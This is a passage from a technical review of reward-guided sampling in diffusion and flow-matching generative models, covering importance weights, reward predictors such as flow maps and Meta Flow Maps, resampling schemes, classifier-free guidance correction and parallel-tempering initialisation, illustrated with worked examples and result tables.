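That reversal is usually unknown, and so is the density ρ₁ inside ρ̃. The way out is to choose the time reversal of the *base* sampler instead. By Bayes' rule it is

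c(x|x′) = p(x′|x) ρ_t(x)/ρ_{t+h}(x′)

with ρ_t now the density of the samples that the base sampler really produces. Multiplied over all steps, these densities cancel each other, the first and last cancel ρ₀ and ρ₁, and only exp(r(x₁)) ∏ p/q remains. Blessing, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, a related model for crystals with mixed elements, carry the same derivation over to states that combine continuous atomic positions with discrete element labels.

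Both models also use the general formula with other kernels. To correct the network's errors, they set ρ̃ to the Boltzmann density exp(−energy/k_BT), where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. This density is known up to a constant, so the weight can be computed without any terms cancelling, and the backward kernels can come from the learned reverse SDE with drift b_t − ε_t s_t. The average weight is then an unbiased estimate of the normalising constant, which gives the free energy. An imperfect network makes the weights more uneven but doesn't bias their average. Cheng and colleagues found the weights too uneven to use directly at low temperatures, so they computed the constant at a high temperature and used another estimator to extend it to lower temperatures.

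For steering, they used the p/q weight to estimate the free-energy barrier that a particle in a model glass must cross to escape its neighbours. They obtained 4.20 ± 0.38 k_BT, compared with 3.97 k_BT from conventional simulation. This estimate depends on the sizes of the weights, not just on which samples score well, so it is a fairly demanding test of the formula.

### One trajectory, two weights

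The difference is clearest in unguided sampling, where g = 0. In that case p equals q at every step and the weight is exp(r_t(x_t)), which depends only on the particle's current position. The base sampler's reversal is also the proposal's reversal, so no other backward kernels can do better.

The log-weight equation gives something else. It allows an extra drift (ε_t + χ_t)∇r_t with a free coefficient χ_t, and unguided sampling is the case χ_t = −ε_t:

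dA_t/dt = ∂_t r_t + b_t·∇r_t − ε_t(Δr_t + s_t·∇r_t + ‖∇r_t‖²)

The trajectories are the same as before, but two that end at the same image now generally receive different weights because of the choice of backward kernels. In continuous time, the log-weight equation corresponds to a backward drift of b_t − ε_t s_t + (χ_t − ε_t)∇r_t, while the path ratio uses b_t − ε_t s_t. The drifts agree only when χ_t = ε_t, which gives the full guidance 2ε_t∇r_t.

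A Gaussian example shows how much this matters. Take one-dimensional standard Gaussian data, the reward r(x) = x and the intermediate reward r_t(x) = t x, so the tilted distribution has mean 1. With exact velocity and score, constant noise, very small steps, many particles and no resampling, the effective sample size as a share of the number of particles is:

| Extra drift | Noise level | Path ratio | Log-weight equation |
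|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 37% | 19% |
| None | 10 | 37% | 0.05% |
| ε∇r_t | 1 | 69% | 54% |
| ε∇r_t | 10 | 38% | 87% |
| 2ε∇r_t | 1 | 92% | 92% |
| 2ε∇r_t | 10 | 1.4% | 1.4% |

All of these weights are correct on average. For unguided sampling, the path ratio always performs best, and its advantage grows with the noise level. With half-strength guidance, the ranking depends on the noise level. Strong noise keeps the guided particles close to the intermediate distribution ρ_t exp(r_t), so the backward kernels underlying the log-weight equation are nearly the exact reversal of the guided sampler.

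The failure in the last row comes from the proposal. Since t x is not the value function, full guidance with this much noise overshoots and produces samples with mean 1.7. Changing the backward kernels couldn't fix this, because they don't affect the average weight at each endpoint.

### One formula for any proposal

The Radon–Nikodym estimator, which He, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2026) present in *RNE*, leaves both the proposal and the backward kernels open. (A Radon–Nikodym derivative is a density ratio, here between two distributions over trajectories.) Write p̄(x|x′) for the time reversal of the base sampler. Each step then multiplies the weight by

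exp(r_{t+h}(x′) − r_t(x)) · p(x′|x)/p̄(x|x′) · c(x|x′)/q(x′|x)

By Bayes' rule, the middle factor equals ρ_{t+h}(x′)/ρ_t(x), the change in the base density along the step. A user supplies functions for the four step probabilities, and the rest of the code stays the same when the proposal changes. Setting c = p̄ gives the weights used by the twisted diffusion sampler and Feynman–Kac steering.

Choosing a different c can reduce the scatter but requires knowing p̄. For a perfect model and very small steps, p̄ has drift b_t − ε_t s_t. For a learned model, this drift is only approximate, and the error enters the weights. He et al. bound the error in the log-weight by a term proportional to the score error and a term proportional to the square root of the step size. Setting c = p̄ cancels the unknown term and removes this error.

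The freedom to choose the backward kernels can be useful. He et al. trained a model of a small molecule, alanine dipeptide, at 800 kelvin and sampled it at 300 kelvin, which means raising the density to a power β instead of tilting it by a reward. With all of the temperature correction in the proposal, the distance between the sampled and true energy histograms was 0.386 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 60% in the proposal and 40% in the backward kernels, it fell to 0.034. This split also changes the proposal, so the gain does not come from the backward kernels alone.

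Some choices of c are invalid. In the preprint of *RNE*, He, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2025) also claimed exact weights for this temperature change with an imperfect model, but the published paper limits exactness to reward tilting. The preprint's construction raises a backward density to the power β. The result generally does not integrate to one, so the step-by-step integration that proves the general formula fails.

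Ratios of forward to backward steps can also introduce numerical error. If the noise level changes during a step and each direction uses the level at its own starting point, the two Gaussians have different widths, and every coordinate adds an error to the log-weight. He et al. reduce this error by comparing each step with one from a Gaussian reference process that runs in the same direction. The plain ratio p/q avoids the error because both steps run forward with the same width.

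### One step of the algorithm

The pseudocode below advances N particles from t to t + h. Each particle stores its position x, its log-weight A and its current intermediate reward R. At t = 0, A and R are zero. The coefficient κ sets the guidance strength, with 0 for none, ε for half and 2ε for full.

```
for each particle i:
    f  = b_t(x[i]) + ε * s_t(x[i])          # base drift
    g  = κ * ∇r_t(x[i])                     # guidance
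    z  = standard Gaussian noise
    x' = x[i] + (f + g) * h + sqrt(2*ε*h) * z
    R' = r_{t+h}(x')
    A[i] = A[i] + R' - R[i]
                - h * |g|^2 / (4*ε)
                - sqrt(h / (2*ε)) * dot(g, z)
    x[i] = x'
    R[i] = R'

W[i] = exp(A[i]) / sum over j of exp(A[j])
ESS  = 1 / (sum over i of W[i]^2)

if ESS < threshold:
    draw N indices with probabilities W
    copy x and R from the drawn particles
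    set every A[i] = 0
```

At t = 1, r_t is the true reward, and the remaining weights W belong to the finished samples. With κ = 0, the algorithm needs only reward values, so the reward can be a black box such as a physics simulation.

The path-probability ratio is the default for a learned model that takes a moderate number of noisy steps, because its weights are exact for the steps the sampler actually takes. It also extends to models that generate discrete tokens, where steps have probabilities but the state has no gradients. The log-weight equation is exact only in the limit of small steps and with an exact velocity and score. It can still be the better choice when guidance is at half strength and the noise is strong, as in the Gaussian example. Only the log-weight equation works for guidance without noise, and in that case it again includes the Laplacian of the intermediate reward.

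## Predicting the final reward from a half-finished sample

Both ways of computing the log-weight need an intermediate reward r_t that is zero at the start and equals r at the end. Any smooth function of this kind gives correct weights in theory, but a poor one favours the wrong particles early on, and the later corrections make the weights uneven. Because r scores only finished samples, the usual solution is to predict the finished sample, score the prediction, and multiply by t so that the reward phases in gradually:

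r_t(x) = t · r(prediction made from x at time t)

There are four common ways to predict:

- **The noisy sample itself.** The sampler scores x as if it were finished, which needs no network evaluation.
- **The denoiser.** The prediction is the average completion D_t(x) = E[x₁ | x_t = x], which equals x + (1−t)b_t(x). The sampler computes b_t anyway, so the prediction is free, but differentiating it takes a backward pass through the network.
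- **The flow map.** The prediction is X_{t,1}(x), the point where the base model's ODE would end. It takes one to four extra network evaluations, and a backward pass if the sampler uses the gradient.
- **Several sampled completions.** The sampler draws K possible endings and takes the log of the average exp(r), which estimates the value function. This takes at least K network evaluations and K reward evaluations.

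A small example shows how far they can disagree. Suppose the data are one-dimensional and equal to −1 or 1 with equal probability, and a particle is at x = 0.1 at t = ½. Its completions are 1 with probability 0.60 and −1 with probability 0.40. For two different reward functions, the predicted rewards before multiplying by t are:

| Prediction | Reward 1.5(1 + x) | Reward 3x² |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy sample | 1.65 | 0.03 |
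| Denoiser | 1.80 | 0.12 |
| Flow map | 3 | 3 |
| Very many completions (the value function) | 2.52 | 3 |

With the reward 3x², both possible endings have a reward of 3. The denoiser predicts the average of the endings, about 0.2, which never occurs in the data and has a reward of only about 0.12. This difference between the reward of the average and the average reward is called the Jensen gap. It can have either sign. With the reward −3x², the denoiser's prediction has a reward of about −0.12, while every possible ending has a reward of −3. For images, the average of many plausible pictures is a blur, and a reward model trained on sharp pictures may give it almost any score.

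With the linear reward, the denoiser gives exactly the average reward, 1.80, which is still below the value function.

The flow map always predicts a possible finished sample, but only one. At x = 0.1 the predicted reward is 3, although 40% of the completions have a reward of 0. At x = −0.1 the predicted reward is 0, although the value function is 2.16. The prediction is constant on each side of zero, so its gradient there is zero and guidance does not push particles towards the better mode.

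### How the errors depend on the noise

Kim (2026), in *VaLoP*, derived the error in the denoiser's gradient. The gradient of the expected reward is a covariance over completions:

∇E[r(x₁) | x_t = x] = t/(1−t)² · Cov(x₁, r(x₁) | x_t = x)

Differentiating r(D_t(x)) gives the same covariance with r replaced by its linear approximation around D_t(x). This gradient therefore omits the nonlinear part of the reward across the completions, which matters most early in the run, when the completions can span several modes. On the text-to-image model SD3.5-Medium, Kim found that a single step guided by the denoiser's prediction raised a learned score of human preference less than half as much at high noise as at low noise.

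For Gaussian data and a linear reward, Kim shows that the gradient at the end of a single deterministic path grows without bound relative to the gradient of the expected reward as the noise increases. The flow map predicts exactly where such a path ends without guidance, so the result applies to the flow map too. Multiplying by t keeps the ratio finite, although it can still be large.

One can also train a network to predict the reward directly from noisy samples, as classifier guidance does. Such a network usually learns from a fixed dataset, and at high noise its prediction drifts towards the average reward of that dataset instead of that of the model's own samples. As a compromise, Kim's method takes one deterministic step to a less noisy state, evaluates the trained network there, and carries the gradient back to the current state. For two preference rewards, this worked best when the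 step left 60% to 80% of the current noise.

### With a flow map, the log-weight is the average predicted reward

Sabour and colleagues use the flow map's prediction in a method called Flow Map Trajectory Tilting (FMTT). It uses half-strength guidance, ε_t∇r_t, for which the log-weight equation is

dA_t/dt = ∂_t r_t + b_t·∇r_t

The right-hand side is the rate at which r_t would change if the particle followed the base model's ODE from its current position. For most predictions, computing this rate requires derivatives in both time and space, but with a flow map these derivatives cancel.

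To see why, write R_t(x) = r(X_{t,1}(x)) for the predicted reward. All points along one ODE trajectory have the same endpoint, so the predicted reward is constant along the trajectory:

∂_t R_t + b_t·∇R_t = 0

Now substitute r_t = t R_t. By the product rule,

∂_t r_t + b_t·∇r_t = R_t + t(∂_t R_t + b_t·∇R_t) = R_t

The final log-weight is therefore

A₁ = ∫₀¹ r(X_{t,1}(x_t)) dt

The log-weight is the particle's predicted reward, averaged over the run. The prediction changes because the particle follows the guided SDE, whose noise and guidance keep moving it from one ODE trajectory to another. If the predicted reward is 1 for the first half of the run and 3 for the second, the log-weight is 2.

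A₁ is 2, even though the finished sample's reward is 3, because the weight corrects only for the growing factor t, which gradually tilts the target further toward the predicted reward. Movements caused by noise and guidance need no correction, because half-strength guidance balances the noise around the intermediate distribution ρ_t exp(r_t), just as the score balances it around ρ_t. If the noise level is zero, there is no guidance either, so the prediction never changes and A₁ = r(x₁). The method then reduces to reweighting finished samples.

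The formula needs no derivatives, and the sampler has already computed the prediction for its guidance. At any other guidance strength, the Laplacian of r_t reappears in the formula. The formula also assumes an exact flow map, because the derivatives do not cancel with an inexact one.

The factor t makes r₀ zero, so the sampler can start from untilted noise. Setting r_t = R_t instead would keep the log-weight constant, so all particles would count equally, but r₀ would then be the reward of the flow map's output from pure noise. That reward is not zero, so the sampler would again need tilted starting noise.

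### The optimality theorem for Gaussian data

Sabour and colleagues prove that the flow map gives the least variable weight updates in one simple case. The data are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation c in every direction, and the reward is r(x) = β u·x, where u is a unit vector and β > 0 sets the strength. At time t the base model's samples have standard deviation

σ_t = √((1−t)² + c²t²)

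All the deterministic predictions now multiply x by a number ℓ_t, which is 1 for the noisy sample, c²t/σ_t² for the denoiser and c/σ_t for the flow map. With c = 0.1, a particle one standard deviation from the centre at t = ½ is at x = 0.50. The flow map predicts a final position of 0.10, which is one standard deviation of the data from the centre. The denoiser predicts 0.01. Using the noisy sample itself as the prediction gives 0.50, which is five standard deviations of the data from the centre.

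The intermediate reward is r_t(x) = β t ℓ_t u·x. Its standard deviation across particles is βm_t, where m_t = tσ_tℓ_t, because tilting a Gaussian by a linear reward shifts the mean and leaves the width alone. Substituting r_t into the log-weight equation gives

dA_t/dt = β (dm_t/dt) · (u·x)/σ_t

If the particles follow the intermediate tilted distribution, u·x has variance σ_t², so the variance of dA_t/dt is β²(dm_t/dt)². Adding this up over the run gives the accumulated variance:

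β² ∫₀¹ [d/dt (tσ_tℓ_t)]² dt ≥ β²c²

The lower bound holds because m_t must go from 0 to c for any prediction with ℓ₁ = 1. Over a fixed distance and time, the average squared speed is smallest when the speed is constant. Constant speed means tσ_tℓ_t = ct, or ℓ_t = c/σ_t, which is the flow map.

For c = 0.1, the integral gives:

| Prediction | m_t at t = ½ | m_t at t = 1 | Accumulated variance ÷ β² | Relative to the minimum |
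|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sample | 0.251 | 0.1 | 0.229 | 23 |
| Denoiser | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.030 | 3.0 |
| Flow map | 0.050 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 1 |

Scoring the noisy sample creates reward differences by the halfway point that are two and a half times as large as the final ones, and most of this must later be undone. The denoiser, by contrast, predicts almost the same final sample for every particle until late in the run, so nearly all of the reweighting happens near the end.

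The theorem compares only predictions that rescale x, and it assumes enough particles and resampling to keep the particles on the intermediate distribution. It also applies only to half-strength guidance, and a different strength can reverse the ranking. In this Gaussian case, the width of the completions doesn't depend on x, so the value function equals r(D_t(x)) plus a number that depends only on time. With full guidance, memoryless noise and r_t(x) = r(D_t(x)), every particle has the same weight throughout, so a flow map can't do better than the denoiser. This r_t doesn't need the earlier factor t, because D₀(x) = 0 already makes it start at zero.

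### Tests on a ring and on handwritten digits

Sabour and colleagues also compared the three deterministic predictions on two-dimensional data. The base model generates points on a ring, and the reward favours points on the ring that lie along a zigzag. They ran 10,000 particles for 500 steps and resampled whenever the effective sample size fell below 90% of the particle count. To measure accuracy, they computed a distance (the sliced Wasserstein distance) to correct samples obtained by rejection sampling:

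| Prediction | Resamplings | Distance from the tilted distribution | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sample | 155 | 0.857 | 0.972 |
| Denoiser | 198 | 0.977 | 0.976 |
| Flow map | 6 | 0.089 | 0.971 |

When the final reward was predicted using the noisy sample or the denoiser, the particles collapsed into a few small blobs. Resampling probably caused this, since it permanently discards particles whose weight is low at that moment, including ones whose weight would have recovered. The mean rewards are almost identical, so a user who looked only at the reward would miss the collapse.

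The test favors the flow map because Sabour and colleagues made the reward nearly flat away from the data, to imitate rewards based on vision-language models. The flow map's predictions lie on the ring, where the reward is informative, while the denoiser's early predictions lie somewhere inside the ring.

The second test used a model of MNIST handwritten digits, with 128 particles and a mild reward for images classified as zeros. The researchers varied the guidance strength as well as the prediction. They found the correct average reward and average classifier uncertainty by reweighting 51,200 unguided samples. Only half-strength guidance matched both values to within the error bars. At that strength, the flow map gave the most even weight updates.

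At the three other settings, which included full guidance and no guidance, the flow map gave the least even updates and the denoiser the most even. This fits the Gaussian case, where the weights stay constant under half-strength guidance if r_t is the flow map's predicted reward, and under full guidance if r_t is the value function, which was apparently closer to the denoiser's prediction. The weights for the three settings are also correct in theory, but they involve the Laplacian of r_t. The researchers estimated its effect from 400 random perturbations per step, which may explain why the results were off.

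Both tests are small. In their text-to-image experiments, Sabour and colleagues keep the highest-scoring particles and do not use the weights, so those experiments test the flow map's predictions but not the integral formula.

This approach also requires a trained flow map. Sabour and colleagues distilled one from the image model FLUX.1 [dev] in about four hours on eight A100 GPUs. The distillation is done only once and does not depend on the reward. For discrete data, a flow map also outputs soft mixtures of categories, while the reward model was trained only on definite ones. *Categorical Flow Maps* (2026) describes ways to guide the sampler despite this difference.

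### Sampling several endings with Meta Flow Maps

A deterministic map gives only one completion of a half-finished sample, and simulating several is slow. In a 200-step run, simulating eight completions at every step takes about 160,000 network evaluations per particle.

Potaptchik and colleagues reduce this to about 1,600 with Meta Flow Maps, which generate a random completion in one evaluation. The network takes the half-finished sample x, its time t and Gaussian noise z, and outputs a finished sample, so redrawing z gives another completion of the same x.

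Each training example mixes a data point x₁ with noise twice, independently. One mixture is the half-finished sample. The other is a point on a path from fresh noise to x₁, and the network learns to move along this path given the half-finished sample. Because x₁ is a random draw from the many data points that could have produced the same half-finished sample, the network learns the whole distribution of completions over many examples. These are the completions of the base SDE at the memoryless noise level, and a change of variables adapts the network to other ways of mixing data with noise.

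An existing model can also serve as the teacher. A weighted average of a half-finished sample and a second noisy copy of the same finished image is a less noisy copy that carries as much information about the image as the two together. The pretrained network can denoise this average. GLASS Flows uses this denoising to sample completions with an ODE, without training, and the Meta Flow Map compresses that ODE into one step.

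The concurrent paper *Diamond Maps* (Holderrieth, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distills GLASS Flows into a similar one-step sampler. It also describes how to make an ordinary flow map random by adding noise again, so that existing distilled models can estimate the value function.

Potaptchik and colleagues tested sampled completions on a mixture of three Gaussians for which they could compute the correct answer. Two to four completions per step gave more accurate samples than either diffusion posterior sampling, which scores the denoiser's prediction, or the twisted diffusion sampler with 4,096 particles. On MNIST, the target was a mix of the digits 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 in the ratio 1:1:2:2:4. Diffusion posterior sampling produced far too many of the dominant digit, while the Meta Flow Map's proportions approached the correct ones as the number of completions grew. *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete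 Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction* (2026) reports a similar pattern for discrete data, using a model of DNA sequences. Averaging over sampled completions estimated the value function more accurately than scoring a single clean prediction, and the error kept falling as the number of completions rose from 5 to 50.

The extra completions matter most early in the run. In the examples Potaptchik and colleagues show from their ImageNet model, the completions of one noisy image visibly differ at t = 0.2 but are nearly identical at t = 0.4. A sampler could therefore draw several completions early and switch to a single prediction later.

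The ImageNet Meta Flow Map was initialized from a deterministic flow map and became somewhat worse at plain generation. Its Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, was 3.72 in one step and 1.97 in four, compared with 2.16 and 1.51 for the deterministic map. The estimate of the value function is also still biased because it uses a finite number of completions. Potaptchik and colleagues prove that the error in the final distribution shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(number of steps) + 1/(number of completions), but the bound's constant factor grows exponentially with the dimension, so the bound is uninformative for images.

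Their largest experiment measured only reward. Steering with one completion per step gave a higher reward than the best of 1,000 unguided images, using less than a hundredth of the network evaluations. They had to rescale the steering gradients because some were very large, so the steered images do not follow the tilted distribution.

Weights could correct such errors, and the path-probability ratio works even with random predictions. The estimates cancel in the sum of reward changes, so a bad estimate makes the weights less even but doesn't bias them. This requires the sampler to store each estimate with its particle and reuse it when subtracting. The integral formula doesn't apply to random completions, because their rewards are not constant along the base model's ODE.

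## Keeping the weights from collapsing

A good prediction of the final reward makes the weights more even, but with strong rewards and large images, a few particles can still hold almost all the weight. Resampling is the standard remedy, and most others either fix its side effects or reduce the need for it.

### Why strong rewards and many dimensions spread the weights

When the log-weights are roughly Gaussian with variance v, the effective sample size is about e^(−v) times the number of particles. For unguided particles, doubling the reward doubles every difference in log-weight and so quadruples v. The Gaussian example in the previous section behaves the same way, since its accumulated variance is proportional to β². If v starts at 0.1, the effective sample size falls from 90% of the particle count to 67% after one doubling of the reward and to 20% after two.

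Higher dimension has a similar effect, because the variances of independent details add up. If each of 100 details in an image contributes 0.1, then v is 10 and the effective share is one in 22,000, so an ordinary batch amounts to a single sample.

### Resampling in stages

Because the weights are exponentials, a log-weight variance of 10 does far more damage in one piece than in ten pieces of 1. Suppose a sampler divides its run into R equal stretches, resamples at the end of each, and gains independent log-weights in different stretches. It can then estimate the normalising constant Z by multiplying together the average weights of the stretches. With N particles and a total variance of 10, the relative variance of this estimate is about R(e^(10/R) − 1)/N. For a standard error of 10%, the sampler needs:

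| Stretches | Particles needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (no resampling before the end) | 2,200,000 |
| 2 | 29,500 |
| 5 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 1,700 |

Further stretches bring little, since the number never falls below 1,000.

Sabour and colleagues, who restate a more general theorem by Syed and colleagues, note that independence assumptions like this one hold approximately only if the sampler makes extra random moves between its steps. Copies of a particle start out identical and keep gaining the same weight until something separates them. The theorem also implies that, for a given number of resamplings, the variance is lowest when they are placed so that every stretch between them contributes equally to the spread of the weights.

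Resampling itself adds randomness. The simplest scheme draws N particles independently, with probabilities equal to the normalised weights. Even when the weights are all equal and need no correction, about 37% of the particles are not drawn and disappear. Samplers therefore often resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, which Sabour and colleagues set at 85% of the particle count for their MNIST digits.

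*Systematic resampling* loses fewer particles than independent draws. It lays the normalised weights end to end on a line of length 1, places a mark at a random point in the first 1/N of the line, and adds the other N − 1 marks at a spacing of 1/N. Each particle gets one copy for every mark on its segment. For example, if four particles have weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first mark is at 0.1, the other marks fall at 0.35, 0.6 and 0.85. The first particle gets two copies, the second and third get one each, and the fourth disappears. The first particle survives wherever the first mark falls, because its segment is longer than the spacing. Under independent draws it would disappear 13% of the time.

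When the weights are equal, this scheme leaves every particle in place, so it needs no threshold. *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues, 2025) applies it at every step within a chosen time interval, using only the weight gained in that step.

They also describe a continuous-time version that stores no weights. In this version, a(x) is dA/dt, the growth rate of the log-weight at x, and ā is its average over the particles. A particle with a below-average growth rate jumps at rate ā − a(x) to the position of a particle with an above-average growth rate, chosen with probability proportional to a − ā. For example, if four particles have growth rates 3, 1, 0 and 0, then ā is 1. In a time step of 0.01, each of the last two has a 1% chance of jumping to the first. The second particle's growth rate equals the average, so it doesn't jump and no particle jumps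 to it.

These jumps change the density at the same rate as reweighting would. Where a is below its average ā, the density falls at a rate of (ā − a) times itself. The total shortfall below the average equals the total excess above it, so the arriving particles raise the density elsewhere at a rate of (a − ā) times itself.

Resampling reduces the variety of the batch, whichever scheme is used. Skreta and colleagues generated molecules intended to bind two proteins at once by sampling from a sharpened product of two models' distributions. Resampling improved the average docking scores from −8.2 and −8.1 to −8.6 and −8.7 (lower is better), but the diversity score fell from 0.88 to 0.81, and the share of molecules that were both valid and unique fell from 94% to 88%.

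### Thermodynamic length and the time schedule

How much the weights spread also depends on the time steps. Let δ(t) be the variance of dA/dt across particles that follow the intermediate tilted distribution, which is proportional to ρ_t exp(r_t). Over a step of length h, the log-weights gain a variance of about δ(t)h². The *thermodynamic length* of the path of distributions is

Λ = ∫₀¹ √δ(t) dt

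Λ is the length of the path and doesn't depend on the speed of travel along it. With K steps, the variances gained at each step add up to at least Λ²/K, so if Λ doubles, keeping this minimum the same takes four times as many steps. Reaching the minimum requires √δ(t)·h to be equal for all steps, which means short steps where the weights change quickly and long steps elsewhere.

A pilot run is enough to find such a schedule. If g is the factor by which a step multiplies a particle's weight, then

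D = log(average of g²) − 2 log(average of g)

estimates the variance gained in that step, where both averages use the particles' weights from before the step. Adding up √D over the run gives an estimate of Λ. The next run places its times so that each step covers an equal share of this total, and one can repeat the procedure to refine the schedule.

In the Gaussian example of the previous section, √δ(t) equals β|dm_t/dt|, so Λ is β times the total distance that m_t travels. For data with standard deviation 0.1, m_t rises from 0 to 0.1 without turning back under both the flow map and the denoiser, so Λ is 0.1β for both. The denoiser's accumulated variance was three times the minimum only because the time steps were equal, while half of the change in its m_t comes after t = 0.87. A schedule with half of its steps there would remove the disadvantage. Scoring the noisy sample itself makes m_t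 rise to 0.25 and then fall, for a total distance of 0.41, so even the best schedule leaves the variance about 17 times the minimum, compared with 23 times for equal steps.

This equality between the denoiser and the flow map is specific to the example. On MNIST with half-strength guidance, Sabour and colleagues measured the shortest thermodynamic length for the flow map, so its advantage there did not come only from timing. The time steps must also give an accurate solution of the SDE, and a schedule chosen only for the weights may not. One can instead keep the time steps and replace the factor t in the intermediate reward with a function that grows at a better pace.

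### Nearly identical images from Stable Diffusion XL

Skreta and colleagues met severe collapse when they corrected classifier-free guidance, the usual way to make an image model follow its prompt more closely. This type of guidance runs the network with and without the prompt and combines the scores as γ s_t(x | prompt) + (1 − γ) s_t(x), with a scale γ above 1. The intended target is the prompted model tilted by the reward

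(γ − 1) log[ρ_t(x | prompt) / ρ_t(x)]

This reward is zero at t = 0, where both densities are the same Gaussian. Guidance alone misses the target, and the missing log-weight grows at the rate

dA_t/dt = ε_t γ(γ − 1) ‖s_t(x | prompt) − s_t(x)‖²

The sampler has already computed both scores, so the weight requires no extra model evaluations. Unfortunately, the squared difference adds up over all the coordinates of the image, and a scale of 5.5 multiplies it by almost 25. On the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL, resampling with these weights filled each batch with images that differed only in minor details, even when the batch was large.

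The researchers tried two ways around this. In the first, they kept the weights as derived, ran a batch of 64 particles, saved a single image, and started again from new noise for the next one. In the second, which they call clipping, they divided the log-weights by a constant and resampled only during part of the run, since the weights varied most near the end. One clipped batch of 1,024 particles gave about 16 distinct images. They compared both versions with ordinary guidance on eight prompts, each asking for two objects in two different colours. ImageReward is a learned score of human preference, which here served only to evaluate the images:

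| Sampler | Scale γ | Particles per prompt | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance alone | 7.5 | 16 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Corrected, as derived | 5.5 | 16 batches of 64 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Corrected, clipped | 5.5 | 1 batch of 1,024 | 1.13 | 0.28 |

The corrected samplers ran 64 times as many trajectories as the baseline, and the comparison has no baseline that picks the best of 64 guided images. The guidance scales differ too. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the weights.

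With clipping, the sampler no longer targets the tilted distribution. If two particles differ by 10 in log-weight, their correct weights differ by a factor of 22,000, but dividing the log-weights by 10 reduces that factor to 2.7. Outside the resampling interval, the sampler makes no correction. The clipped particles follow a distribution between the guided one and the tilted one, and adding more particles does not bring it closer to the target. The clipped version still scored higher on ImageReward, which measures how appealing the images are, not how closely they follow the tilted distribution.

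### Separating copies in deterministic sampling

Copying a particle helps only if the copies become different samples. In an SDE, fresh noise makes the copies diverge. Under the ODE, two copies at the same x follow the same path to the same image, so every resampling permanently reduces the number of distinct outputs.

Switching to the SDE is the obvious fix. In theory it leaves the densities unchanged, but it can make the samples worse with few steps. Lian, Zhao and Schön (2026), who introduced noise-rejuvenated sequential Monte Carlo, found that an SDE solver lowered the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3 from 0.72 to 0.59, even without any reward or resampling.

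Their method keeps the ODE and adds noise only when it resamples. For each resampled particle, it mixes the denoiser's prediction D_t(x_t) with new Gaussian noise z:

x̃_t = t D_t(x_t) + (1−t) z

The ODE then continues from x̃_t. Two copies share the same prediction but receive different noise, so they separate. The new noise has standard deviation 1−t, so copies made early can become quite different images, while copies made late change only slightly. This step lowered the GenEval score only from 0.72 to 0.71 when applied to Stable Diffusion 3 without a reward.

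Lian and colleagues then steered with ImageReward, using four particles, 50 steps and a resampling every five steps between steps 5 and 35. They measured variety by the average LPIPS distance between images from the same prompt, a learned measure of how different two images look:

| Model | Sampler | LPIPS distance | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Independent samples | 0.69 | 1.08 |
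| | Resampling only | 0.15 | 1.28 |
| | Resampling with new noise | 0.37 | 1.27 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | Independent samples | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| | Resampling only | 0.19 | 1.24 |
| | Resampling with new noise | 0.36 | 1.22 |

Adding new noise restores part of the lost variety and barely lowers the reward. But the whole procedure offers little to a user who wants only one good image. At 200 network evaluations per prompt on Stable Diffusion 3, its best image had an average ImageReward of 1.372, compared with 1.370 for the best of four independent samples. The procedure also took longer, at 18.7 seconds compared with 14.6 for the independent samples.

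Lian and colleagues acknowledge that adding new noise does not exactly preserve the model's distribution. This is because the denoiser supplies an average completion where a random one is needed. If the data are one-dimensional and standard Gaussian, the particles at t = ½ should have variance 0.5. The denoiser's predictions have variance 0.5, while finished samples should have variance 1, so mixing the predictions with new noise gives particles with variance ¼ × 0.5 + ¼ = 0.375. The ODE carries this shortfall to the end, and the finished samples have variance 0.75. A randomly drawn completion, such as the output of a Meta Flow Map, would have variance 1 and preserve the model's distribution.

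### Starting from better noise

Resampling can only copy samples already in the batch. If the noise during the run is moderate and one starting point in 10,000 leads to the desired arrangement of objects, a batch of 100 contains no such starting point 99% of the time.

Kim and Lee (2026) argue in *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* that sequential Monte Carlo often fails at this first step. They prove that if a fraction p of the starting points leads to a much higher predicted reward than the rest, the KL divergence from the tilted starting distribution to the ordinary Gaussian is at least of order log(1/p). By the result of Chatterjee and Diaconis, the number of particles must grow exponentially with this divergence.

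As a remedy, they draw the starting noise from a tilted distribution, proportional to the Gaussian density times exp(r₀), where r₀(x₀) is the reward of an image predicted in one step from the pure noise x₀. An exact denoiser would be useless here because it predicts the same average image from every x₀. The experiments use FLUX.1 [schnell], a distilled model that, much like a flow map, can give informative predictions even from pure noise.

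Markov chain Monte Carlo can sample such a distribution. A chain proposes a change to the current noise vector, then accepts or rejects it so that the chain's states follow the target distribution in the long run. But a chain easily gets stuck. To move from an image with two of four objects in the right place to one with all four, it may have to pass through worse images, and it rejects nearly every such step.

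*Parallel tempering* runs several chains at once and divides the reward by a different temperature in each, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8. The hot chains see a flatter landscape and move freely between modes, while the cold chain samples the actual target. Every few steps, neighbouring chains may exchange states. If the colder chain has temperature T and reward r, and the hotter one has T′ and r′, they exchange with probability

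min(1, exp[(1/T − 1/T′)(r′ − r)])

With temperatures 1 and 2, a hot state of reward 5 always replaces a cold state of reward 2. If the rewards are reversed, the two states swap 22% of the time. This rule preserves every chain's target and lets the cold chain take over a mode it would not have found alone. The cold chain's states then become the starting particles. They already follow the tilt exp(r₀), so their log-weights start at zero and include only later changes in the intermediate reward.

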